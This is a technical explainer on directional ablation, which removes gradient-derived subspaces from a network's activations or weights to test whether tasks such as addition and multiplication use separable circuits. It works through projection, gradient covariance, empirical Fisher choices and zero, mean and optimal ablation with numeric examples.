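# Directional ablation as a test of whether network circuits are separable in activation space

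## What the test asks and the ideas it rests on

In directional ablation, an experimenter removes chosen directions from a trained neural network's internal values and measures what the network can no longer do. Suppose a network has learned both to add and to multiply. If the experimenter can remove its ability to add and leave its multiplication working, the two tasks depend at least partly on different things inside the network. If every attempt to damage addition also damages multiplication, the network mixes the two, at least along the directions the experimenter tried. The result matters to researchers who hope to understand a network piece by piece, and to anyone who wants to delete one ability and keep the rest.

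### Activations, directions and gradients

A neural network computes in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers that an input produces at a given point in the network are the activations at that point. A list of d activations is a vector, which can be treated as a point in a d-dimensional activation space with one axis for each number. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, has a separate activation vector for each token (a word or symbol of the input) at every layer. An experimenter therefore has to specify the site, meaning the layer and token position where she reads or changes the vector.

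*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, describes the transformer's main vector, the residual stream, as a running sum to which each layer adds its output. In a network built for several tasks, the layers that all tasks use form the shared trunk. Each task has its own readout head, a linear layer that turns the trunk's final vector into scores for the possible answers.

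Two dimensions are enough to show what removal does. Let the activation vector at some site be h = (3, 2), and let addition depend on it only through the direction u = (1, 0). A direction here is a vector of length one. The component of h along u is the dot product u·h: multiply the matching coordinates and add the results, which gives 3. Let multiplication depend on the direction v = (0, 1), along which h has the component 2. The dot product of u and v is zero, so the two directions are orthogonal, that is, at right angles. To remove addition's direction, the experimenter subtracts from h its component along u:

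h′ = h − (u·h)u = (3, 2) − 3·(1, 0) = (0, 2)

This operation is a projection. Addition's component is now 0, and multiplication's is still 2.

Suppose multiplication's direction is instead v = (0.6, 0.8), which also has length one. The cosine of the angle between u and v is their dot product, 0.6, so the angle is about 53 degrees. The projection now reduces multiplication's component from 0.6·3 + 0.8·2 = 3.4 to 1.6, a loss of more than half, although the experimenter meant to remove only addition. In general, removing u lowers the component along v by (u·h)(u·v), so the loss depends on both the cosine and how far the activation extends along u. With a cosine of only 0.08, the vector (3, 2) loses about a tenth of its component along v, while (30, 2) loses more than half.

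Real activation spaces have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and a task may need several directions. All the vectors made by adding multiples of those directions form a subspace, which the experimenter can project out at once.

The experimenter uses gradients to find the directions. A task's loss is the measure of error that training reduces. The gradient of the loss with respect to the activation vector gives, for each coordinate, how fast the loss rises as that coordinate increases. In the example, if the correct value of addition's component is 5 and the loss is half the squared error, ½(u·h − 5)², then the gradient at h = (3, 2) is (3 − 5)u = (−2, 0). It lies entirely along u because the second coordinate has no effect on addition. Gradients differ between inputs, so she combines them in a covariance matrix and keeps its top k eigenvectors, the k directions along which the gradients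 are largest overall. These eigenvectors span the task's gradient subspace.

The last term is the circuit, the part of a network's computation that produces its behaviour on one task. Barez and colleagues define it as a subgraph whose nodes are components or the features they represent, and whose edges are the flow of information between them. A circuit runs through many layers, so a subspace at one site is more like a cross-section of it.

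### Three senses of "separable"

Tasks can be separable in a network in three senses, and much of the difficulty in reading the test comes from running them together.

- Geometric separability: the tasks' subspaces are nearly orthogonal at a site.
- Causal separability: removing one task's directions leaves the other tasks working.
- Computational separability: different steps or components compute the tasks, so that the network does more than read one shared result out along different directions.

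The test measures geometric and causal separability, but researchers easily take a good result as proof of computational separability too. Xu introduced the test under this name in the preprint *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026), and concluded from such a result that "the shared trunk implements separable computations for each task".

The angle between two directions is not enough to establish whether they are causally separate. In the example of the vector (30, 2) above, the directions were almost at right angles and the damage was still large. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) examined two directions that affect whether a language model answers from the text it has been given. In the smaller of two models, their cosine was 0.146, which looks small but is 5.7 standard deviations from chance in a space of 1,536 dimensions. The paper treats near-orthogonality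 as weak evidence and relies instead on an intervention that adds one direction while continuously projecting out the other. The added direction kept its effect in three of four comparisons.

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which split activations into a large set of features, to find the feature that best matched each of several concepts, such as tense or sentiment. They then pushed the activations of two language models along these features. The features did not interact, since the effect of pushing two at once was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. Yet a single feature often shifted many unrelated concepts. The ratio of a feature's effect on its own concept to its summed effect on the unrelated ones averaged between 0.25 and 0.84, depending on the model and the autoencoder. These experiments amplified features,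 whereas ablation removes them, and not interacting is a different property from being at right angles. But the conclusion Mueller and colleagues draw still applies here, that establishing whether two mechanisms are independent requires comparing the network's behaviour before and after an intervention.

Two tasks can be causally separable without being computationally separable. Suppose that an early layer computes a number t that both tasks depend on, and a later layer copies it into both coordinates, so that h = (t, t). Addition uses the first coordinate and multiplication uses the second. Projecting out (1, 0) leaves (0, t), which ruins addition and leaves multiplication intact, even though the two tasks share every step before the copying.

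Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran into the same problem with a machine that engineers fully understand. They simulated the chip of an early video game console and disabled its transistors one at a time, checking whether each of three games would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some transistors were needed for only one game, but calling one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be a mistake, because they carry out simple general functions such as adding binary digits.

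Language models reuse computation too. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama applies ordinary base-10 addition to cyclic concepts such as the months. In the layers around the important computation, the subspaces that carried the answers in different tasks overlapped far more than random subspaces, so the sharing was visible in the geometry. The copying example shows that sharing isn't always visible this way. Nearly orthogonal readout heads are even weaker evidence of separate computation, since they describe only how the network uses the trunk's final vector. Xu's companion paper, *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026), reports such heads, with cosines below 0.08 in absolute value, on top of a fully shared trunk.

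The reverse inference also fails, because two circuits that share no components may write their results along the same direction. Removing that direction would then damage both tasks.

### The steps and their assumptions

The test has four steps. First, the experimenter computes each task's gradient subspace at a site to choose the directions. Second, she removes one task's subspace by projection. Third, she scores the damage with a selectivity index, which compares the accuracy lost on that task (self-damage) with the mean accuracy lost on the other tasks (collateral damage). Fourth, she compares this score with the chance level, which is the score that removing the same number of random directions would give.

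Each step takes something for granted. The test rests on five assumptions, any of which can fail and produce a misleading score.

1. Linear subspaces carry the tasks. This is a form of the linear representation hypothesis, on which directions in activation space stand for concepts. Barez and colleagues find good support for a weak version, in which some concepts have such directions, and substantial evidence against the claim that all do. They regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation in some settings. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) goes further and predicts orthogonal subspaces, one for each factor that is conditionally independent in the process that generates the data. It is not obvious that the sum and the product of the same two numbers are factors of that kind.

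2. Gradients find the directions in use. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, whereas ablation makes a large one. Some evidence suggests that the approach can work. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) built a subspace from stacked gradients and split a steering vector (a vector added to activations to change a model's answers) into the part inside that subspace and the part outside. The inside part kept 93.3 to 103.5% of the vector's measured effect, and the outside part almost none. Random vectors within the same subspace had a much weaker effect, though, so a gradient subspace can contain the important direction along with others that matter less.

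3. Removal is a fair counterfactual. The experimenter wants to know how the network would behave without the information for addition and with everything else unchanged. The projection should therefore take out that information alone, and it should not leave a vector so unusual that later layers fail for that reason. Even the choice of replacement value matters. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, found that fixing a unit of an image classifier at its average activation did more harm than fixing it at zero.

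4. Damage is comparable across tasks. Accuracy counts right answers and ignores how narrowly the network reached them. When multiplication's component fell from 3.4 to 1.6 in the example above, the answer would have stayed correct if the best competing score was 1. The collateral damage would then have been zero, although more than half of the component had gone. A task with a narrower margin would have failed under the same loss.

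5. The angle between directions is meaningful. Angles depend on the scale of the axes. Suppose that two tasks use the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are orthogonal. Multiply the first coordinate of every activation by three and let the next layer divide by three. The network's outputs are the same as before, but the tasks now use the directions (⅓, 1) and (⅓, −1), whose cosine is −0.8. The method of analysis can also create right angles. *The geometry of cognition* (2026), a review of work on populations of neurons, points out that principal component analysis makes its axes orthogonal by construction, so that orthogonality is informative only where the method does not impose it. Gradient subspaces pass this check between tasks: the eigenvectors for one task are orthogonal to each other by construction, but nothing forces them to be orthogonal to another task's.

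The fifth assumption depends on what it means for two directions to be independent. *Parasite Features* (2026) distinguishes independence in the data, where the two directions correspond to causally unrelated features, from independence in the model's computation, where moving along one direction does not shift a decision that depends on the other. Features that are causally related in the data can still be independent in the model. Addition and multiplication may therefore be separable inside a network even though they share their inputs, but finding out requires an experiment on the network.

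### Where the parts come from

The damage score follows the logic of lesion studies in neuropsychology. If damage to one brain area impairs one function and spares another, and damage to a second area does the reverse, the pattern is called a double dissociation. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the standard example, in which lesions in Broca's area impair speech production and lesions in Wernicke's area impair speech comprehension. Researchers take such a pattern as a sign that the two areas function relatively independently. Critics object that this inference presupposes a brain made of modules. The objection applies to artificial networks too, since, as *Systemic neuropsychology* notes, double dissociations can arise in distributed networks that have no separable components in a strong modular sense. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage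 in Connectionist Networks*, trace the use of simulated lesions to the wave of network models of cognition in the 1980s and 1990s.

Morcos and colleagues moved ablation into activation space and borrowed a selectivity index from neuroscience. Their index, like the one in the present test, is a difference divided by a sum, but it compares a unit's average activity on its preferred class with its activity on the other classes. This measures what a unit responds to, which turned out to be a poor guide to how much ablating the unit harms the network. In their networks for the CIFAR-10 image set, the rank correlation between selectivity and the harm done by ablation was negative, at −0.428. The present test avoids this particular problem because its index is calculated from the damage that ablation causes.

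Removal by projection comes from work on linear concept removal. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) trains a linear classifier to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations, projects out the direction that the classifier uses, and repeats the process with new classifiers. It then measures how the model's behaviour changes. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) cites evidence that this repeated projection also makes random changes to the rest of the representation, and shows that mean projection and LEACE are more targeted.

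The present test replaces the classifier's directions with those of a task's gradient subspace. Xu put the parts together in February 2026 as "gradient-based directional ablation" and applied it to small transformers that perform three arithmetic tasks. (The preprint's title page gives the year as 2025, evidently a slip, since it cites papers from 2026.)

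## Choosing the directions from gradients

The first step of the test turns a task into a small set of directions. For task A, the experimenter runs an example through the network, computes the task's loss L_A, and takes its gradient with respect to the activation vector h at the chosen site, g = dL_A/dh. She repeats this for N examples and averages the product of each gradient with its own transpose:

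C_A = E[g gᵀ] ≈ (1/N)(g₁g₁ᵀ + … + g_N g_Nᵀ)

If h has d coordinates, C_A is a d × d matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the average product of the gradient's i-th and j-th coordinates. The k eigenvectors of C_A with the largest eigenvalues span the task's gradient subspace.

If four examples have gradients (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), the outer products of each gradient with itself average to a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 0.5. Its eigenvectors are the two axes, with eigenvalues 2 and 0.5, so for k = 1 the experimenter keeps (1, 0).

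She has to take the gradients one example at a time because these four add up to zero, so averaging them first would leave nothing. *Recoverable but Not Stationary* (2026) defines a task's subspace by the same covariance and eigenvectors, but in the space of the network's weights and with one gradient per minibatch (a small group of examples processed together). Directions in which the examples of a minibatch have opposing gradients therefore partly cancel out. An ordinary covariance also subtracts the average gradient, which she should not do. If all four gradients were (2, 0), subtracting their mean would leave a matrix of zeros and remove the only direction that affects the loss.

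### What an eigenvalue measures

For any direction u, the quantity uᵀC_A u equals E[(u·g)²], the average squared slope of the loss along u. When u is an eigenvector, this is its eigenvalue. Constantine, Dow and Wang (2013) prove this in *Active subspace methods in theory and practice* for engineering simulations, where the output may depend mainly on a few combinations of a hundred inputs. They call the span of the leading eigenvectors the active subspace, and the gradient subspace is constructed the same way, using activations instead of inputs. The eigenvalues sum to the average squared length of the gradient, so the first direction in the example above accounts for 2/2.5, or 80%, of it. Because the slopes are squared, a direction along which the loss rises for half the examples and falls for the other half counts as much as one along which it always rises.

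Constantine and colleagues also prove that if every eigenvalue after the k-th is zero, the function has the same value at any two points that differ only along the discarded directions. Their proof concerns one function, with gradients taken over the whole region of interest. In this test, each example has its own label, and therefore its own loss function, and the experimenter takes gradients only at activations that the network produces. A projection can move h far from all of those activations. The eigenvalues also do not depend directly on how far the activations extend along a direction, so the loss can be sensitive to a direction that the network hardly uses.

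### The gradient at the last site

At the last site, where the readout head takes over from the trunk, the gradient has a simple formula. Let h be the vector that the head receives. The head is a matrix W_A with one row w_j for each possible answer j, and it gives each answer a score, or logit, z_j = w_j·h. (A constant added to each logit would not change what follows.) The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_i exp(z_i). The usual loss for classification, cross-entropy, is −log p_c, where c is the correct answer. Written out in logits, it is

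L_A = −z_c + log Σ_i exp(z_i)

The derivative of the second term with respect to z_j is p_j. The first term contributes −1 for the correct answer and 0 for every other. If y is the vector with a 1 for the correct answer and 0 elsewhere, the gradient with respect to the logits is therefore p − y. Since z = W_A h, the chain rule gives

g = W_Aᵀ(p − y), and so C_A = W_Aᵀ E[(p − y)(p − y)ᵀ] W_A

Both p and y sum to 1, which allows a more telling form of the same gradient:

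g = Σ_{j≠c} p_j (w_j − w_c)

Each wrong answer contributes to the gradient the difference between its row of the readout head and the correct answer's row, weighted by the probability the network gives that wrong answer. The gradient directions at this site therefore depend on the readout head and the network's errors, and the trunk affects them only through those errors. With 97 possible answers, as in Xu's arithmetic tasks, the gradients span at most 96 dimensions, regardless of the trunk. If the rows of one head are orthogonal to the rows of another, the two heads' gradient subspaces at this site are also orthogonal, even when the trunk computes both answers from one shared result.

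The trunk has more influence on the gradient at an earlier site. The gradient there is Jᵀg, where g is the gradient at the last site and J is the Jacobian of the layers in between, the matrix of partial derivatives of the final vector with respect to the earlier one. J varies from input to input because those layers are nonlinear. The gradient still contains the factor p − y, which creates a difficulty at every site.

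### How errors weight the examples

The probabilities of the wrong answers add up to 1 − p_c, so the gradient at the last site is 1 − p_c times a weighted average of the row differences. The gradient shrinks as the network becomes confident of the right answer. C_A squares the gradient, so if the row differences are of similar length, an example with p_c = 0.5 counts (0.5/0.001)² = 250,000 times as much as one with p_c = 0.999.

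In a well-trained network, almost every example is of the second kind. Xu trained on half of the 9,409 possible pairs of numbers, about 4,700 examples. Suppose a network predicts all but one of them at 0.999 and the last at 0.5. That last example contributes 0.25 to the sum of squared errors, or 98% of the total, while the others together contribute 0.0047. The top eigenvector would then be almost exactly that example's gradient.

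This weighting does not affect the test at the last site when a task has only two answers, because every gradient there lies along the same line, w₁ − w₂. With 97 answers, however, a handful of errors involves only a few of the row differences. The experimenter then removes directions chosen from examples on which the network does poorly, and measures the damage mostly on examples on which it does well.

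### The choices in turn

Xu's February preprint describes the procedure in one sentence. It gives k = 10 but does not specify the token position, the examples, the labels or any normalisation, each of which can change the subspace.

The experimenter first chooses the site. The last site is the easiest to analyse but the least informative about the trunk. At earlier layers, the experimenter must either pick one token position or treat the vectors of all positions as one longer vector. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* uses the position just before the model's answer, in the layer closest to three quarters of the way through the network.

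That paper also replaced the loss with a logit margin, the difference between the logits of two answer letters. At the last site, the gradient of a margin is w_a − w_b for every input, so confident examples keep their weight. The part of the steering vector inside the resulting subspace had only 15.4% of the vector's squared length but kept nearly all of its effect. However, the paper built the subspace from the same letter logits that it then scored, which favours a strong result. Margins are also less convenient with many answers, because 97 answers form 4,656 pairs. The experimenter might compare the correct answer with the highest-scoring wrong answer on each example, but this is a further choice.

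Training examples and held-out examples (those the network never trained on) differ mainly in the network's errors on them. A trained network may have almost no loss on its training examples, so its gradients there can be tiny. On held-out examples it makes mistakes, and one confident mistake, with p_c near 0, counts about a million times as much in C_A as a correct answer with p_c = 0.999. If a network gets 1% of 4,700 held-out pairs wrong, those 47 pairs determine C_A almost entirely. Whichever set the experimenter uses, she should measure the damage on other examples, so that the measured effect does not come from peculiarities of the examples used to choose the directions.

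The choice of labels determines how C_A relates to the Fisher information, which measures how strongly a model's predicted probabilities respond to small changes in its parameters. The Fisher information matrix is also an average of products g gᵀ, but its gradients are taken with respect to the weights, and its labels are sampled from the model's predicted probabilities. If the experimenter samples labels in the same way but takes gradients with respect to the activation vector h, C_A is the Fisher information with respect to h. If she uses the true labels, C_A corresponds to the empirical Fisher. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, point out that despite its name, the empirical Fisher is not an estimate of the Fisher information, because the true labels are not samples from the model's distribution. They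 describe conditions under which the two matrices approach each other, but consider these conditions unlikely in practice.

Sampled labels also reduce the weighting problem. With two answers and a probability p for the correct one, the squared length of p − y, averaged over sampled labels, is 2p(1 − p). This is 0.5 at p = 0.5 and about 0.002 at p = 0.999, a ratio of 250 instead of the 250,000 that correct labels give. Confident examples now count for more because the sampled label is wrong about once in a thousand draws, and the gradient is then very large. The result therefore depends on those rare draws. The experimenter can avoid this by computing the gradient for every possible answer and weighting each by its probability, but this takes 97 gradients per example.

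van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, tested how much such details matter. The setting was elastic weight consolidation, a method that uses the Fisher information to protect the weights that earlier tasks need while a network learns new ones. On a sequence of five image-classification tasks, the final accuracy was 84.9% with the exact calculation, 83.8% with sampled labels and 83.3% with true labels, against 69.5% without the method. The exact calculation on only 500 examples still reached 84.6%, and van de Ven recommends using fewer examples over approximating the average. Squaring whole-batch gradients gave 83.4%, but on an easier sequence this variant needed a penalty strength orders of magnitude larger than the exact version did. All of this concerns individual weights, so it does not settle which labels are best for finding directions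 in activation space. It does make the case for reporting the choice.

Dividing each gradient by its length before averaging corrects the weighting more directly. *Task-Sensitive Geometry of Representation Transfer for Object Detection under Image Degradation* (Pham, 2026) does this for networks that locate objects in photographs. Pham's reason is that a gradient's magnitude depends on the difficulty of the object, the scale of the loss and the network's confidence, while the aim is to find directions that matter repeatedly. Each eigenvalue of the normalised matrix is the average squared cosine between its eigenvector and the gradients, and the eigenvalues sum to 1.

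Pham built this matrix from 120 driving scenes and tested it on 120 others by pushing activations along directions derived from a separately trained network. Pushes that lined up better with the matrix tended to change the loss more, with a rank correlation of 0.24 after controlling for the size of the push, and 0.18 in a replication on new scenes. For a second family of directions, which pointed towards a network's activations for the undamaged image, the correlation was 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. In a separate comparison, increasing the step from 0.25 to 4 reduced the correlation from 0.28 to 0.08. Ablation usually takes a large step, so the matrix may predict its effects less well. The experiments used only normalised gradients, so they do not show how much normalisation helps. Normalisation also has a drawback, because an example with a nearly vanishing gradient, perhaps mostly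 rounding error, counts as much as any other.

The last choice is k, the number of directions. *Global sensitivity metrics from active subspaces* (2015) recommends cutting at the largest gap between successive eigenvalues. With a large gap, a modest sample of gradients is enough to estimate the subspace accurately. Without one, a slightly different sample can swap the directions just above the cut with those just below it. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* instead used the smallest of 2, 4, 8 and 16 directions that captured on average at least 90% of the squared gradient length on validation prompts. Neither rule is reliable if raw gradients from a few errors dominate C_A. Three uncertain examples among thousands of confident ones produce about three large eigenvalues followed by a steep drop, regardless of how many directions the task needs.

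### Directions from the activations themselves

The experimenter could also choose directions without gradients, such as the principal components of the activations. These are the directions along which h varies most, whether or not any later layer depends on that variation. Suppose the first coordinate of h varies a hundred times as much as the second, but the readout head's output depends only on the second. The first principal component is then the first axis, while the gradient lies along the second.

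*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) compared the share of the gradient inside a subspace derived from activations with its share in equally many directions outside it, and reports that gradients concentrate inside. Removing a gradient subspace may therefore also remove some of the activations' dominant directions, and damage a task for that reason. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) controls for this problem by comparing directions that distinguish languages inside a model with the top principal components of activations, computed without language labels, and with random directions. The same control would suit this test.

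A difference of means is the average activation for one class of examples minus the average for another. Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, compared such directions with gradient-based ones on 15 tasks and ten language models. For a concept such as grammatical gender, they took contexts that "she" or "he" could complete. The activation method averages the difference between the activations with each word filled in, and the gradient method averages the difference between the loss gradients for the two words. Activation differences were better at detecting which concept was present, and gradients were better at changing the model's behaviour. Gradients with respect to the weights changed behaviour the most, but gradients with respect to the activations achieved most of the improvement over activation differences.

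This supports using gradients for a test that intervenes on the network, with two reservations. Drechsel and Herbold added their directions to the activations or weights, whereas ablation projects directions out. They also averaged signed differences to get a single direction per concept, rather than taking the eigenvectors of a covariance matrix.

Xu's arithmetic networks give a stronger reason to prefer gradients. Every pair of numbers goes through the shared trunk once, and all three heads take the result as input. The trunk's activations are therefore identical for addition and multiplication, so the two tasks have the same principal components and the difference between their means is zero. Differences of means can still separate answers, such as pairs that sum to 5 from pairs that sum to 6, but only the losses distinguish the tasks across the whole trunk.

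### Loss gradients and optimizer updates

Directions could also come from the training process, by tracking how the network's weights moved as it learned the tasks. Two months after introducing the test, Xu published *Gradient-Direction Sensitivity Reveals Linear-Centroid Coupling Hidden by Optimizer Trajectories* (2026), which compares the optimizer's changes to the weights with the gradients of the loss in two-layer transformers trained on arithmetic modulo 97. The directions in this experiment lie in the space of the 131,072 attention weights, not in activation space, so it is only indirectly relevant to the test.

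Xu extracted the top three directions of the updates and, separately, of the loss gradients from a moving window of 20 training checkpoints. To score each direction, Xu moved the weights slightly along it and measured how much the network's sensitivity to its inputs changed. This sensitivity is the gradient of the correct answer's logit with respect to the input vectors, which Xu takes as a sign of the features the network has learned. The coupling ratio is the average squared change over 1,024 inputs, divided by the median result for 20 random directions, so a ratio of 1 is no better than random. The table gives the peak ratios, averaged over the three directions, for networks trained on a single task from the same random seed.

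| Task | Optimizer updates | Loss gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 9.0 | 202 |
| Subtraction | 3.5 | 259 |
| Multiplication | 3.5 | 327 |
| a² + b² | 3.6 | 115 |

The gradient ratios are 23 to 94 times as large, but Xu cautions that the single-task result is nearly a tautology. The loss gradient and the input sensitivity come from the same derivatives of the network, so a step along one is bound to change the other. The ratio for addition was 648 with only the current gradient, 212 with a window of 20, and 140 with a window of 40. The ratios also varied between seeds, from 101 to 327 for multiplication.

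In the multitask network, which had a shared trunk and four heads, the updates performed worse than random directions, with ratios between 0.1 and 0.9. Gradients computed separately for each task gave ratios of about 20 to 45, although multiplication was lower, at 12 to 22. Xu attributes the failure of the updates to four things that the optimizer, AdamW, does to the gradients:

- It adds the four tasks' gradients together. Where two tasks pull a weight in opposite directions, their contributions cancel, and what remains is a compromise that belongs to no single task.
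- Momentum mixes in gradients from earlier steps.
- Adaptive scaling divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of its recent size, which erases differences in magnitude between weights.
- Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero regardless of the tasks.

The explanation is plausible, but the multitask comparison changes two things at once. It uses gradients instead of updates, and it treats the tasks separately instead of summing over them. Computing the top directions of the summed gradient would show how much of the difference is due to the summing alone. Either way, the present test should use the gradient of one task's loss at a time, with the weights held fixed.

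After the network had learned addition, Xu computed a separate gradient for each of 512 examples, subtracted their mean and extracted the top direction. That direction had a cosine of 0.35 with the average gradient, compared with 0.05–0.07 earlier in training. The batch average therefore misses much of what the loss on individual examples is sensitive to, as with the four gradients that add up to zero.

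High coupling did not make the directions necessary for learning. When Xu removed the top three from the attention gradient at every training step, networks learned addition after 3,300 steps on average, compared with 3,358 without intervention. Keeping only those three reduced the time to 1,525 steps, but keeping three random directions reduced it to 1,425. Xu intervened during training, so a trained network could still depend on its gradient directions. Directional ablation tests this by removing them after training.

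## Removing directions from activations or from weights

Once the experimenter has a task's gradient subspace, she has to remove it, and she can do this in the activations or in the weights. Let U be the d × k matrix whose columns are the k eigenvectors. The columns are orthogonal and have length one, so UUᵀh is the part of h that lies inside the subspace. Researchers speak of "projecting out" directions for at least three operations:

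- Activation projection changes the vector at the site while the network runs: h′ = (I − UUᵀ)h, where I is the identity matrix.
- Writer projection changes every weight matrix W that writes its output to the site: W′ = (I − UUᵀ)W.
- Parameter projection treats all the network's weights as one long vector θ and removes directions from that: θ′ = θ − VVᵀθ, where the columns of V are directions in the space of weights.

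Activation projection and writer projection can be the same intervention. Parameter projection is a different intervention and does not directly test activation space.

### When projecting the weights matches projecting the activations

For any input x, W′x = (I − UUᵀ)Wx, so projecting the matrix W has the same effect as projecting its output. In a network without a residual stream, where one layer writes to the site and the next layer reads from it, the two operations are equivalent as long as the experimenter also projects the writing layer's bias (the constant it adds).

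A transformer's residual stream is the sum of contributions from many components, including the original token embedding and the layers (Rushing and Nanda, 2024, *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*). Projecting a direction out of each contribution removes it from the sum only if no contribution is left out. Suppose the embedding contributes (1, 1) and the layers contribute (2, 3), for a total of (3, 4). Removing u = (1, 0) from only the layers' matrices changes the total to (1, 1) + (0, 3) = (1, 4), which keeps a third of the original component along u. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026), a paper on erasing concepts from language models, therefore edits the embeddings as well as the layers.

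The same paper treats activations as rows, so it writes the rule for one direction f as W − (Wf)fᵀ. With activations as columns, as here, that formula removes f from the matrix's input instead of its output. Transposing a matrix in the code can therefore turn one experiment into the other.

Removing a direction from every matrix that writes to the residual stream is equivalent to projecting it out of the activations at every site and token position, because each edited matrix acts at every position and its output passes through every later site. By contrast, if activations are projected at only one site, earlier layers still use the complete vectors and later layers can write along the removed direction again.

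### Projecting the parameter vector

The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) turns the input (1, 1) into (3, 7). Writer projection with u = (1, 0) sets the first row to zero, which changes the output to (0, 7). If the matrix is flattened into the parameter vector θ = (1, 2, 3, 4), this projection removes two parameter directions, (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0). A single direction in activation space thus corresponds to as many parameter directions as the matrix has inputs.

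We now remove one parameter direction that mixes the rows, v = (1, 0, 0, 1)/√2. The component of θ along v is 5/√2, so the projection subtracts 2.5 from the first and last weights and leaves (−1.5, 2, 3, 1.5). The input (1, 1) now gives (0.5, 4.5). For any input x, the output changes by −2.5x, so the direction of the change depends on the input. The outputs can still vary along every direction in activation space. If a parameter direction involves only one matrix, its rank when written as a matrix is the number of activation directions it can affect at that matrix's output. Here the rank is 2, so it can affect the whole output space.

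Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*, measured this spread in the kind of network the test was designed for. Xu took leading directions of the optimizer's updates to the attention weights and moved the weights a short distance along one direction at a time. Xu then recorded how the residual stream at the first token position changed after the last layer, for many pairs of numbers, and computed the effective rank of these changes. The effective rank is m when the changes have equal size along m orthogonal directions and none along any other. It was about 40, out of 128 dimensions, for every direction and every task. Part of the spread must come from the layers themselves, since a change in the first layer also alters what the second layer computes.

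This was a small step along a direction rather than the removal of one, but it was similar in size to removing a random direction. The step was 0.5% of the weight vector's length, and removing a random direction from a vector with 131,072 coordinates typically shifts it by 1/√131,072, or about 0.28%, of its length. Removing a direction along which training has moved the weights a long way could shift them much further.

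If parameter projection damages addition and spares multiplication, it shows that the weights can be changed in a way that harms only addition, but not that addition occupies its own directions at any site. This distinction matters for Xu's February preprint, which describes projecting directions out of "the final weight vector" but draws a conclusion about activation space.

A separate line of research studies how to remove parts of the parameter vector. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) splits the vector into a sum of components, each meant to be one mechanism of the network, so that an experimenter can remove them separately. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) takes the same approach and requires each component to involve as few matrices, and as few ranks within them, as possible. The eigenvectors of a gradient covariance in weight space need not be simple in this sense.

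An older method ranked directions by the effect of removing them from a weight matrix. Krause, Cook and colleagues, in *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks* (2022), studied recurrent networks, which update the same set of activations at every time step. For a direction a of length one, they replaced the recurrent matrix W with

Ŵ = W − a(aᵀW)

Removing direction a from the output of W gives (I − aaᵀ)W, so this is writer projection applied to one writer. The external inputs and the network's previous state can still write along a. A direction's effect is the distance between the next states of the intact and altered networks, measured at more than 100 points along the network's usual paths through activation space. The operative dimensions are the directions with the largest effects, combined over all these points.

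Krause and colleagues rebuilt the weight matrix W of 100-unit networks and counted the dimensions needed to keep the error within four times the original. With operative dimensions, 15 were enough for a task in which a cue indicates which of two noisy signals to follow, and 29 were enough for generating sine waves. With the largest singular vectors of W, their example networks needed 88 and 86. A direction that accounts for much of a weight matrix may therefore matter little to what the network does.

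They also looked for operative dimensions separately for each cue. A matrix built from the dimensions for one cue performed poorly under the other, which suggests that the network used different parts of its weights for the two cues. This is close to the present test, except that they kept the chosen directions and discarded the rest. Their score also involves no loss, whereas a gradient subspace depends on the task's loss. Removing a direction a changes the next state in proportion to the component along a of the vector that W writes, so the highest-scoring direction at any point is the direction of that vector.

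### What replaces the removed component

Activation projection sets the component inside the subspace to zero. The experimenter could set it to any other constant c, a list of k numbers:

h′ = (I − UUᵀ)h + Uc

Zero ablation uses c = 0. Mean ablation uses c = Uᵀμ, where μ is the average activation at the site. Optimal ablation uses the c that minimizes expected loss.

Suppose that h = (3, 4), u = (1, 0), and the average component along u is 2.9. Zero ablation changes h to (0, 4), moving it by 3, while mean ablation changes it to (2.9, 4), moving it by 0.1. Both remove the part of the component specific to this input, which is its deviation of 0.1 from the average. Zero ablation also removes the constant 2.9. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes this difference for attention heads.

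Later layers may depend on the constant. Suppose multiplication uses a unit that outputs h₁ + h₂ − 5 when this is positive and 0 otherwise. The unit outputs 2 for the intact vector, 1.9 after mean ablation, and 0 after zero ablation. An experimenter using zero ablation would record damage to multiplication, even though multiplication needed only a fixed offset from the first coordinate. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) makes the general point that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for a network's components.

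*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) divides the damage from any replacement into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information about the input, which is what the experimenter wants to measure. Spoofing is the harm done by the new value itself. That value can make the network process the input as if it were a different one, or it can conflict with the rest of the activation and produce a state that never arose in training.

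Optimal ablation provably has the lowest loss of any method whose replacement value is independent of the input. The expected loss under a random replacement is an average of the losses under constant replacements, and an average cannot be lower than its lowest member. The optimal constant also carries no information about the input, so any damage such a method does beyond what this constant does must be spoofing.

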